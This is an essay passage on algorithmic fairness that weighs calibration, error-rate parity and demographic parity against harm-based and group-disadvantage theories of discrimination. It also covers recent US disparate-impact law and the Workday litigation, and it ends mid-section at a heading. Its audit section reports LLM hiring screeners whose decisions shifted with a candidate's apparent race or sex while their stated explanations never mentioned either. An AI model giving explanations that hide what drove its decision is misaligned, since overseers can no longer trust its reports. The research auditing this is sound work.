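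If both metrics are only indicators, the impossibility results are less troubling. They imply that when base rates differ, an imperfect system will usually show at least one warning sign, and the auditor then has to find out what caused it.

### What the harm-based account and Khaitan's theory imply

Lippert-Rasmussen's verdict on Job Market rests on judgments about procedural fairness, not on his 2013 principle of producing the most moral value. The implications of that principle and of Khaitan's theory for the metrics are inferences.

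On the harm-based account, failing either metric isn't unfair in itself, because a rate doesn't harm anyone. The bank refused 100 reliable people in group A and 40 in group B, and what matters is how much each of them lost and how badly off they already were. The account does give the bank a good reason to want accurate scores. Suppose the model gives some applicants in group A a 30% risk of default when their real risk is 20%. The bank's cut-off is 25%, so it will refuse them. Both sides lose, because on the earlier figures each loan would on average have earned the bank £400 and, if a default costs the borrower £3,000, been worth £1,000 to her.

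But the harm-based account can also support a miscalibrated score. Suppose the model understates the risk of some poor applicants, so that people whose real risk of default is 30% get loans. As with the relaxed mortgage criteria that Eidelson imagines, these loans may help the borrowers more than they harm the bank, or may leave everyone worse off if defaults are damaging enough. The account therefore supports calibration only in some cases.

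On this account, unequal error rates matter mainly as a sign that harm may be concentrated. Long points out that when many people in a community are detained needlessly, the damage to the community can grow with each case, which would justify more caution about detaining its members.

Long describes a variation on COMPAS that shows why equal false positive rates cannot be valuable in themselves on either theory. Suppose officials use the scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. A false positive is now someone who gets the money but would not have been rearrested, and black defendants still have the higher false positive rate. To equalise the rates, officials would have to require a higher score from black defendants or a lower one from white defendants. Requiring a higher score from black defendants would be objectionable on a harm-based account because poor people would lose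 money, and Khaitan could object that it widened the gap between the groups.

For Khaitan, the two metrics matter at different stages of a claim under the British rule. Unequal false positive rates would help a woman in group A show that the bank's policy disadvantages her group, because the bank refuses loans to reliable borrowers in her group more often. Calibration matters when the bank tries to justify the policy as proportionate, since a score that exaggerates one group's risk is a poor way of limiting losses. But calibration would not be enough to justify the policy if a less harmful system were available.

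Khaitan's theory also partly answers Hu's question about which groups to check. It picks out groups with a lasting gap in advantage between them, such as women and men. Someone concerned about that gap has a reason to care whether a model overstates women's risk on average, even if the average gives little information about Emily.

In Job Market, the theory does not support calibrating the committee's scores by sex, which could exclude every woman and widen the gap. It instead gives a reason to examine the requirement that left only 20 women qualified. If a new employee could learn the job in a few weeks, demanding years of experience might be unjustified indirect discrimination, even though the committee applied the requirement with the same error rates for men and women. Error rates and predictive values could not reveal this, because both are calculated using the employer's definition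 of "qualified".

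## Do the theories support equal selection rates?

The committee in Job Market judged 39% of the men qualified but only 13% of the women. Its equal error rates don't reflect this gap, because they compare qualified men only with qualified women, and unqualified men only with unqualified women. Demographic parity instead compares the share of each whole group that is selected, so someone who cares about lasting gaps between groups might expect it to be the right metric.

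### What Khaitan could want from it

Khaitan did not write his theory with demographic parity in mind, so applying it here is an inference. He thinks discrimination law exists to reduce lasting disadvantage between groups, and demographic parity at least measures who receives the good. The bank in the original tables approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B. Suppose A is a poor ethnic minority, and more of its members would default because employers once kept them out of better jobs. The approval rate counts the people who would default because of that discrimination, but the false positive rate leaves them out because it covers only people who would repay.

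But Khaitan is concerned with gaps that are substantial, pervasive and lasting, and one bank's approval rates can't show that a gap is any of these. Those rates cover one kind of good over a limited period, and a refusal may matter little if other lenders would approve the loan. Demographic parity treats the bank's gap the same way as the gap at a nursery that hires 60% of the women who apply and 30% of the men, even though the nursery's gap doesn't make men a disadvantaged group.

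Selection rates also depend on who applies. Suppose the bank advertises only where one group lives, so that 1,000 of its members apply and only 100 people from an equally large group do. If the bank approves 80% of each group's applicants, it satisfies demographic parity while making 800 loans to one group and 80 to the other. Now suppose instead that the bank has approved 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A, then recruits another 500 and lends to 100 of them. The group's approval rate falls from 50% to 40%, although 100 more of its members have loans.

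Under Khaitan's theory, unequal selection rates are still useful evidence. They can start a claim, as the pass rates did in *Essop*, but the employer or bank may then be able to justify the gap.

### Four-fifths, or no number at all

American employers have long used a looser version of demographic parity called the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) traces the rule to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The bank isn't an employer, but it would fail the same test, since group A's approval rate of 50% is only 62.5% of group B's 80%. It could pass by approving 140 more people in group A or by refusing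 175 more in group B, though the refusals would help nobody in group A.

The rule is a rough guide for spotting a possible problem, not the legal test of discrimination. An employer whose procedure fails it can still defend the procedure as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC (2026) also states that Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Yet Hertweck and her co-authors cite research showing that companies selling hiring software treat the rule as a hard constraint.

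The four-fifths rule is also not a theory of what makes discrimination wrong. The accounts of harm, disrespect and subordination provide no basis for setting the threshold at 80%, and the result can depend on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 96% of another passes easily, although it refuses the second group four times as often. In a small firm, one hire can change the result. An employer who hires four of ten men and three of ten women fails, but would pass by hiring one more woman.

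European courts have no fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) concludes that no single metric or threshold can establish compliance with EU law. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation if they were dismissed. The Court of Justice thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men qualified. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, so it would also pass the four-fifths rule, but women were about 1.4 times as likely as men not to qualify.

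Weerts and her co-authors instead set out the moral assumption behind each metric:

- *Demographic parity* assumes that a person's claim to a benefit does not depend on the recorded outcome, because the records are wrong or because they reflect an injustice that nobody should copy.
- *Equalised odds* lets the recorded outcome justify unequal results, and so accepts the status quo.
- *Calibration* concerns what to believe about people and does not describe a distribution of benefits.
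- *Conditional demographic parity* compares selection rates among people who share some characteristic that could justify a difference, such as the university course they applied for.

The conditional version is the closest to EU law, which lets an employer justify a rule that disadvantages one group. But somebody still has to decide which characteristics applicants must share to be compared. In the town with two postcodes, comparing applicants with the same postcode removed the entire ethnic gap, but the dispute was about whether that comparison was right.

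Weerts and colleagues discuss a legal opinion that comes close to Khaitan's view. In *YS v NK*, a pensioner argued that an austerity measure that cut certain large pensions disadvantaged older men. Advocate General Kokott replied that most of those affected were men because men still earn more and hold more management posts. She thought the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the economic inequality between the sexes. By this reasoning, a bank would need a stronger defence for refusing a poor minority more often than for refusing a rich majority more often, even if the gap in refusal rates were the same. Weerts and colleagues add that the Court does not follow this approach consistently.

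### Does the cause of the gap decide the matter?

Many computer scientists think that whether to equalise selection rates depends on why the groups differ. Hertweck and her co-authors develop a version of this idea, building on a 2016 paper by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. In their model, people are born with some potential, they develop it into abilities, an application records those abilities imperfectly, and a decision-maker acts on the application. *Measurement bias* arises when the application distorts people's abilities. *Life's bias* arises earlier, when schooling, money or connections lead people with equal potential to develop different abilities. Life's bias need not be unjust. For example, some philosophers see no injustice in the advantage that children get from parents who read them bedtime stories.

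This suggests the rule that decision-makers should enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either the records are biased or injustice has made the groups' abilities unequal. Under this rule, the bank should equalise its refusal rates if employers' discrimination explains why group A defaults more often. Hertweck and colleagues find the rule attractive but give a counterexample to each half of it.

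In one case, every group starts with the same risk of a severe congenital disorder. Discrimination has made the green group poor, so more green mothers live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. Doctors therefore treat green mothers more often. To equalise the rates, they would have to withhold the treatment from someone who needs it or give it to someone who doesn't. Nobody has a reason to want either, so nobody has a complaint about the unequal rates, even though an injustice caused them.

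The other case is meant to show that parity can be required even without any past injustice. After a flood, a system decides where to send rescue drones. Because of harmless differences in preference, most of the orange group lives in the crowded city and most of the green group in the suburbs. Sending the drones where they save the most people makes an orange person ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person. Hertweck and her co-authors think fairness calls for more equal chances, because everyone has the same need to be rescued, but they would balance this against the number of lives saved.

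They admit that this second case is weaker, and it may not support demographic parity at all. Suppose the same share of each group lived in the suburbs. The groups' rescue rates would then be equal, but a person in the suburbs would still be only a tenth as likely to be rescued as a person in the city. If that is unfair, it is unfair to individuals, whatever group they are in. A harm-based account doesn't support parity here either. Everyone who is about to drown is roughly equally badly off, so giving priority to the badly off doesn't favour the suburbs.

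### Levelling down

In the treatment case, as in the case of the town that closes its swimming pool to avoid sharing it, equality comes only from making someone worse off. Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that all the main fairness metrics face this objection. He imagines a hospital that uses a system to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Malignant tumours are fatal without treatment, and treatment has severe side effects.

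- *Equal selection rates*: half of the majority's tumours are malignant but only a fifth of the minority's. A perfect system diagnoses the groups at different rates, and the hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people.
- *Equal accuracy*: the system is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure. The hospital could equalise accuracy by making the system worse for the majority.
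- *Equal mix of errors*: in this version, untreated tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients. The system's errors are more often false positives for the majority and false negatives for the minority. To equalise the mix, the hospital could miss more of the majority's malignant tumours. More of them would die, and no minority patient would gain.

Thomsen concludes that there is no moral reason to satisfy any of these metrics for its own sake. He applies the objection to narrower measures too, such as equal false positive rates.

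Some egalitarians accept that levelling down improves things in one respect, equality. Thomsen answers that these egalitarians care about how people's whole lives compare, which a metric doesn't measure. If the majority patients were also the poorer group, making their diagnoses less accurate would bring the metric closer to parity but make people's lives more unequal.

This is a strong argument against treating parity as a goal, but a lack of parity can still be a warning sign. If both groups had malignant tumours equally often, unequal rates of diagnosis would suggest that the system was misdiagnosing people. Thomsen thinks this is why parity seems attractive.

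The Court of Justice has also rejected levelling down as a remedy. According to Weerts and her co-authors, the Court held in *Milkova* that, until new measures restore equal treatment, the disadvantaged group must get the same advantages as the favoured one. In *Cresco*, a private employer had applied a discriminatory law on religious holidays. The Court held that the employer had to extend the benefit to the other workers and could not simply withdraw it. Some software that enforces fairness metrics levels down by cutting benefits for the advantaged group until the groups' numbers match.

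### Counting losses instead of refusals

Thomsen instead proposes looking at which predictions harm people, and how much. In diagnosis, any error is bad for the patient. In a parole decision, any high-risk rating is bad for the prisoner, even a correct one, so prisoners would prefer the system to err towards low ratings. He thinks this helps explain why equal accuracy seems to matter more in some settings and an equal mix of errors in others.

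A loan benefits every applicant if default does borrowers no harm. If default can ruin them, those who would default are better off refused. Suppose a borrower who defaults loses 1 unit of welfare in either group, while a reliable applicant who is refused loses 2 units in group A and 1 in group B, perhaps because people in A have smaller savings and fewer other lenders. This example counts only applicants' losses, not the bank's.

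At present the bank wrongly refuses 100 people in A and lends to 100 who default, so the group loses 200 + 100 = 300 units. B loses 80 units from 40 wrongful refusals and 40 defaults. The bank could reach demographic parity in two ways.

| Policy | Refused in A | Refused in B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 50% | 20% | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Refuse 300 more people in B at random | 50% | 50% | 300 | 350 | 650 |
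| Lend to 300 of those refused in A at random | 20% | 20% | 420 | 80 | 500 |

Refusing 300 more people in B would turn away 285 reliable borrowers and prevent only 15 defaults. B's loss would rise to 350, and nobody in A would gain. The bank could do slightly better by first refusing the riskiest people it now approves, but on the calibrated score described earlier, B's loss would still be 340.

Lending to more people in A would also make the group worse off, even though it looks like levelling up. Four in five of the people the bank refuses in A would default, so 300 extra loans would go to 60 reliable borrowers and 240 people who would default. The group would gain 120 units and lose 240. It would gain overall only if wrongly refusing a reliable borrower did more than 4 units of harm, because for each reliable borrower who gets a loan, four defaulters lose 1 unit each. Choosing more carefully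 wouldn't help, since everyone the bank refuses has the same score of 80%.

On these figures, a harm-based account would therefore support getting better information rather than making either change. If an enquiry identified 50 of the 100 reliable people whom the bank now refuses in A, lending to them would cut the group's loss to 200. Refusal rates would still be far from equal, at 45% and 20%.

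Unequal refusal rates can themselves cause harm that the table leaves out. Thomsen notes that when people learn of unequal treatment, it can encourage stereotypes, humiliate members of the group and destroy their trust. On a harm-based account, these effects could justify moving towards parity. But refusing 300 more people in B loses 270 units, so the change would have to prevent at least that much harm from stigma and distrust.

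Thomsen also considers an objection he calls "Musical chairs". A university with 100 places will disappoint the same number of applicants however it ranks them, so a ranking that disadvantages a minority seems to redistribute harm without adding any. He replies that the minority applicants are often more vulnerable. In the loan example, moving a loan from a reliable borrower in B to a reliable borrower in A reduces the total loss by 1 unit. This reply works only if the minority has more to lose. If a refusal hurt everyone equally and both groups were equally well off, then on a harm-based account, giving nearly all the places to one group could be wrong only because of its wider effects.

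He also excuses errors that seem unavoidable too quickly. He says that if developers have too little data to make the system more accurate for minority patients, its extra errors do not harm those patients through unequal treatment. But a hospital that spent ten years collecting data only on the majority could have avoided the shortage, so the errors look unavoidable only if one ignores the hospital's earlier choices.

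### Exclusion that one system's figures cannot show

A refusal from one lender does much less harm than a refusal from all of them. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the reliable people in group A. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same reliable person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 5. Of the 500 reliable people in A, 100 would then be unable to borrow anywhere, whereas with independent mistakes there would probably be none. Each lender's refusal rates and error rates would be the same in both cases.

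Creel and Hellman worry about arbitrary rules because they can cause this kind of exclusion. A current American lawsuit raises the issue in hiring. The plaintiff alleges that screening software from one company, Workday, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues more broadly that a model's statistics are weak evidence of what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black ones, which nobody could have predicted from the model alone. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, both groups gained about equally, and the scores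 were no more biased than the judges had been.

Narayanan gives another example from hiring. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mainly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. Even if each tool selected every racial group at the same rate, poorer people would still bear most of the burden of performing for a machine. Narayanan also doubts that many of these tools work. One gave a candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the video. A tool that chose people at random would satisfy demographic parity on average, even though it would be useless to an employer.

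His argument counts against judging a model by its output, but not against comparing groups. Researchers discovered the problem in Kentucky by comparing selection rates, though they used how often judges released white and black defendants instead of the scores. Narayanan allows that fairness metrics can serve as diagnostics, but never as constraints that a system has to satisfy.

Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not scholarship, should settle how much disparity is acceptable. But voters would still need reasons to debate, such as claims about harm or lasting disadvantage. They could also use better evidence of how much decisions harm people. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that the researchers concluded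 no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them. Results from a similar survey about loan refusals and defaults could replace the invented figures in the loan example.

### Disparate impact law in 2025 and 2026

American law has moved away from judging decisions by their unequal effects. The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991, as SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, recounts. Since April 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing from it:

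- On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", in words that Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes. The EEOC later decided to stop investigating such cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.
- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, as National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) reports.
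- In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its rules on lending, with effect from 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the Bureau's reading of the statute.
- In July 2026, the EEOC proposed to end employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff. Its agenda that month also projected a final rule in November rescinding parts of the Uniform Guidelines, according to National Law Review.

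In a June 2026 opinion directly relevant to demographic parity, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) complained that disparate impact, as agencies have interpreted it, works as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Software companies that treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint give this complaint some support. But "qualified" is a large concession, because an employer may keep a test with unequal pass rates if the job requires it.

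The opinion would also make claims harder to win. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), workers would have to trace the gap to one particular policy and show that the employer could have used another that worked just as well. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* describes the administration's position as requiring evidence of discriminatory intent as well as a statistical gap. Neither Khaitan's theory nor a harm-based account supports requiring proof of intent, since a rule can widen a gap or hurt people whatever its author intended.

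Workers can sue despite the opinion. The most prominent case about algorithms is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin in California preliminarily allowed it to proceed as a collective action. The proposed group is everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* from Mealey's.

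Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought the court could decide for all of them together whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. This approach makes a claim against a single supplier practical. It fits less well with Narayanan's point about Kentucky, because a recommendation's effect on an applicant depends partly on how the employer uses it.

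In 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, but Lin refused to dismiss the claims, according to the trade publication HR Dive. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that in June she granted part of Workday's motion but also let claims under California law continue. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

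EU directives expressly prohibit indirect discrimination, and member states must put that prohibition into national law. For goods and services such as loans, the directives cover only race or ethnic origin and sex. Group A could therefore bring a claim if it were an ethnic minority, but not if its members had only poverty in common. Claimants don't need a full set of selection rates. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that a university's exam software often failed to recognise the student's face, apparently because the student had dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held in an interim ruling that this experience, together with published research on face recognition, was enough to require the university to prove it had not discriminated.

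## May a system treat groups differently to meet a metric?

A bank that wants its error rates or refusal rates to match across groups can look for better evidence about each applicant, but the quickest way is often to give each group its own cut-off score. Two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions, and the one who is refused can complain that the bank, in trying to be fair, has discriminated against him.

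### The same score, different answers

The bank in the original tables refused 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, all with scores of 80%. Suppose a better model can tell some of them apart. In A, 100 people score 30% and the other 400 score 92.5%. In B, 20 people score 30% and the other 180 score about 86%. These scores are still calibrated, and they all exceed the bank's cut-off of 25%, so it refuses the same people as before. It could raise the cut-off to 35%, either for group A alone or for everyone. Each loan at a 30% risk costs it £400 on average.

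| Cut-off | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Extra cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for everyone | 20% | 5% | None |
| 35% for A, 25% for B | 6% | 5% | £40,000 |
| 35% for everyone | 6% | 3.25% | £48,000 |

Raising the cut-off for group A alone almost closes the gap in false positives, but it increases A's false negative rate from 20% to 26%, while B's stays at 20%. It can also lead to different decisions for people with the same risk. Darnell's pay is low because employers discriminated against him as a black man. Owen, who is white, is poor because a flood destroyed his workshop. Both have a 30% risk of default, but if Darnell belongs to group A and Owen to group B, Darnell gets a loan and Owen doesn't.

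The rule directly discriminates against Owen, because it refers to group membership and he would have got the loan if he had belonged to A. This doesn't settle whether the rule wrongs him.

The policy in the last row of the table applies the same cut-off to Darnell and Owen and still closes most of the gap, at an extra cost of £8,000. This works because few people in B score between 25% and 35%. Where many do, a common cut-off could cost far more, and the bank would have to choose between closing the gap and avoiding the complaint that it treats the groups differently.

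### Predicting better or sharing differently

A lender can use group membership to estimate risk more accurately, or to change who gets loans at a given risk, and an outsider may be unable to tell which it is doing. Suppose an older score gives some people in groups A and B a 30% risk of default. In B, 30% of them default, but in A, where people have had fewer chances to build a credit history, only 20% do. A bank that seeks only profit will lend to these people in A, gaining £400 per loan on average, and refuse those in B. An auditor who saw only the old scores would think the bank had a more lenient cut-off for A, although it applies the same risk cut-off to both groups.

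A bank that cared only about repayment would still want to know an applicant's group for the first use, but not for the second. Someone who thinks people with equal risks have a claim to equal treatment will accept the first use more readily than the second.

But a rule that allowed only predictive uses of group membership would have odd results. In Lippert-Rasmussen's Job Market case, calibrating the committee's scores by sex made them more accurate but left an employer with no reason to hire any of the 18 qualified women the committee had identified. The rule would permit that adjustment and forbid one that kept the women under consideration. Khaitan's theory and a harm-based account both assess a policy by its effects on people, so better prediction counts in its favour but does not justify it by itself.

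### Does Owen have a complaint?

Schoenbaum (2017), in *The Case for Symmetry in Antidiscrimination Law*, calls a discrimination law symmetrical if it protects people on both sides of a trait and asymmetrical if it protects only one side. American law contains both kinds. *The Symmetry Principle* (2017) points out that the main employment statute protects black and white workers, and men and women, whereas the age discrimination statute protects only workers over forty. The age statute would therefore let an employer favor older workers over younger ones, but not the reverse.

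Some egalitarians care about people's standing in relation to one another. Steuwer argues in *Equal and Ashamed?* that their ideal requires laws that allow affirmative action for disadvantaged groups and prohibit it for advantaged ones. This creates a problem for them, because the state would have to declare which groups are badly off, and they often criticise rival views for requiring demeaning official declarations.

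Khaitan gives Owen some protection but does not put him in the same position as Darnell. His theory recognises discrimination against a dominant group as the collateral form of the wrong. He treats affirmative action separately and defines it as a measure designed to benefit members of a protected group because they belong to it. He judges the legitimacy of such a measure by considering the interests of its beneficiaries, the organisation that adopts it, the members of the dominant group who lose by it, and the public. Owen's loss therefore counts against the measure but does not by itself make it illegitimate. *Affirmative Action in A Theory of Discrimination Law*, the anniversary article of July 2026, builds on this framework.

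By inference, the framework would permit the bank to use the higher cut-off for A only if the loans narrowed the gap between the groups. Thirty of the 100 new borrowers will default, and if default ruins them, the policy could widen the gap. A lenient cut-off for B would widen the gap, so it could not be defended this way.

In *Making Sense of Affirmative Action*, Lippert-Rasmussen examines six arguments for affirmative action and five objections to it. He finds each objection either flawed or quite limited in what it implies, and thinks that two of the arguments, from preventing discrimination and from equality of opportunity, strongly support many schemes. Owen's complaint is the reverse discrimination objection, that preferring Darnell for his race wrongs Owen in the way racism wronged Darnell. In *Respect and Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen says this objection looks decisive, but rebuts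 it.

A harm-based account offers one reply to this objection, though it works better for loans than for jobs. If the bank has enough money for every applicant it accepts, the new policy takes nothing from Owen, because the bank would have refused him under the old one too. His only complaint is that he would have done better as a member of A. An employer with one vacancy cannot help one applicant without denying another the job, so answering the objection there requires weighing one applicant's loss against the other's gain.

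However, giving priority to the badly off doesn't clearly support a separate cut-off for group A. As before, it treats Owen and Darnell alike, apart from the wider effects of racial inequality. Some members of A are also well paid, so a loan to them adds less moral value than the same loan to Owen. A lenient cut-off for poor applicants from any group would follow the principle more closely than a lenient cut-off for group A.

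India has long reserved university places and public jobs for disadvantaged castes, and since 2019 it has also reserved some for poor people from upper castes. Khaitan's theory gives little support to the newer quota, because upper castes are not disadvantaged as a group, but a principle that gives priority to the worst-off individuals could support it, if the people who benefit are among them.

On a disrespect account, the answer depends on why the bank adopted its cut-offs. A lenient cut-off for the majority was disrespectful when it came from counting only their interests, and Owen can ask why a lenient cut-off for group A is any better. Suppose the managers believe that each loan to group A does £800 of good by weakening a racial pattern of poverty. They then lend to its members whenever 2,000(1 − p) + 800 exceeds 6,000p, which is when the risk p is below 35%. These managers give Owen's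 interests the same weight as Darnell's, and their additional reason for lending to group A has nothing to do with either man's worth. Managers who chose 35% because they cared less about white applicants would make the same decisions but would wrong Owen.

Another reply to Owen is that he has lost nothing he was entitled to. In *Affirmative Action and Liberal Rights*, van der Vossen (2026) argues that people have no just claim to opportunities they had no right to enjoy, so substantial affirmative action in hiring and admissions is consistent with even the strongest liberal rights. If white workers have better prospects partly because employers excluded black workers, they had no right to some of those prospects. This argument applies better to a man who got a job that should have been open to Darnell than to Owen. Owen is also claiming only that the bank should not count his race, and a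 person can have that claim without having a right to a loan.

### What audits of hiring models have found

Employers increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to screen job applicants. Researchers test these models for bias by submitting the same CV under different names, much as economists have long tested employers. The results matter here because the direction of the bias has changed.

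Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each model decided, yes or no, whether to offer phone interviews to candidates in 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair differed only in having a typically black or typically white name. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points, with a plus sign where the model favoured white or male names.

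| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only the 2023 model significantly favoured white or male candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the pattern in the original data, then brought some models close to neutral. However, their experiment does not test that explanation.

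A small average gap can also hide unequal treatment in individual cases. GPT-oss-120b had a race gap of 0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, favouring the black candidate in 1,421 and the white candidate in 1,382. It would pass a test of equal selection rates even though its decisions depended on the candidate's name in thousands of cases.

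Bias can be larger when the task is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models real CVs with the names changed and instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the instructions kept racial and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps reached up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the diversity language from one company's description made little difference.

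Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which one model changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. Removing names may not be enough, because the models also favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically black college. Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to race or sex and setting it to a neutral midpoint for every candidate.

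Studies of gender point mostly the same way, but the sizes vary widely:

- Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 CVs into Japanese format and gave them to five models. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.
- *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found women 14.46% more likely than identical men to be hired, with all its models pooled.
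- *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) made models choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Gemma chose the woman 87.3% of the time and Ministral 1.4%.

Two later audits found little evidence of demographic bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

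These null results are good evidence about simple requests to newer models. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so the results don't show that the same models would stay neutral when given the kind of company details that Karvonen and Marks added. The direction of the bias can also differ between groups. Roy and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment in which models gave women's names higher scores but black men's names lower ones. And changing a name tests only for direct discrimination. A model could ignore names and still reject one group more often because of its members' schools or gaps in employment.

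### What changes when the bias changes direction

An employer might find that its model favours black applicants by 3 points over white applicants with the same CVs, as Llama-3.1-8B did. The philosophers discussed here did not write about these audits, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

The employer can't call the model's preference for black names affirmative action in Khaitan's sense, because nobody designed it to benefit anyone. A rejected white applicant therefore has an ordinary claim. But given the law's purpose, there is less reason for concern than if the model favoured white names. In a large field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, American employers favoured white names by 1.6 points, and GLM-5.1 favours black names by the same amount. If half of all employers relied on that model and half on recruiters like those in the experiment, the average gap would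 roughly disappear. Using a model that favoured white applicants would both breach the duty not to discriminate and work against the law's purpose, since it would add to a gap that recruiters already create.

On a harm-based account, the direction of a bias matters only because of its effects. Missing one interview does equal harm to white and black applicants who are equally well off. But Lippert-Rasmussen expects harm to rise steeply as refusals accumulate, and a black applicant is more likely to have been treated the same way elsewhere. A 3-point bias against black applicants therefore does more harm than a 3-point bias in their favour. That could change if most employers bought the same model that favours black applicants, because white applicants would then face the same small disadvantage everywhere.

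Eidelson's account comes closest to judging a bias against men and a bias against women in the same way. The model has no attitudes, so any disrespect lies with the people who use it. A manager who learns that the model marks men down, and leaves it alone because they are only men, discounts their interests just as a manager who ignores a bias against women discounts theirs. The two biases differ more on an account based on demeaning treatment. In a society where few people believe men are inferior, a preference for women's names doesn't obviously express that belief, whereas a preference for men's names repeats a familiar message that women are inferior. On Moreau's view, a bias against white applicants does not subordinate them, but it could burden their deliberative freedom, as the resort owner burdened that of his white staff.

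None of these accounts gives the employer a reason to keep a bias that it discovered by accident and cannot justify. They differ on how urgently the employer should fix the bias and whether it may consider race in doing so.

### Colour-blindness and positive action

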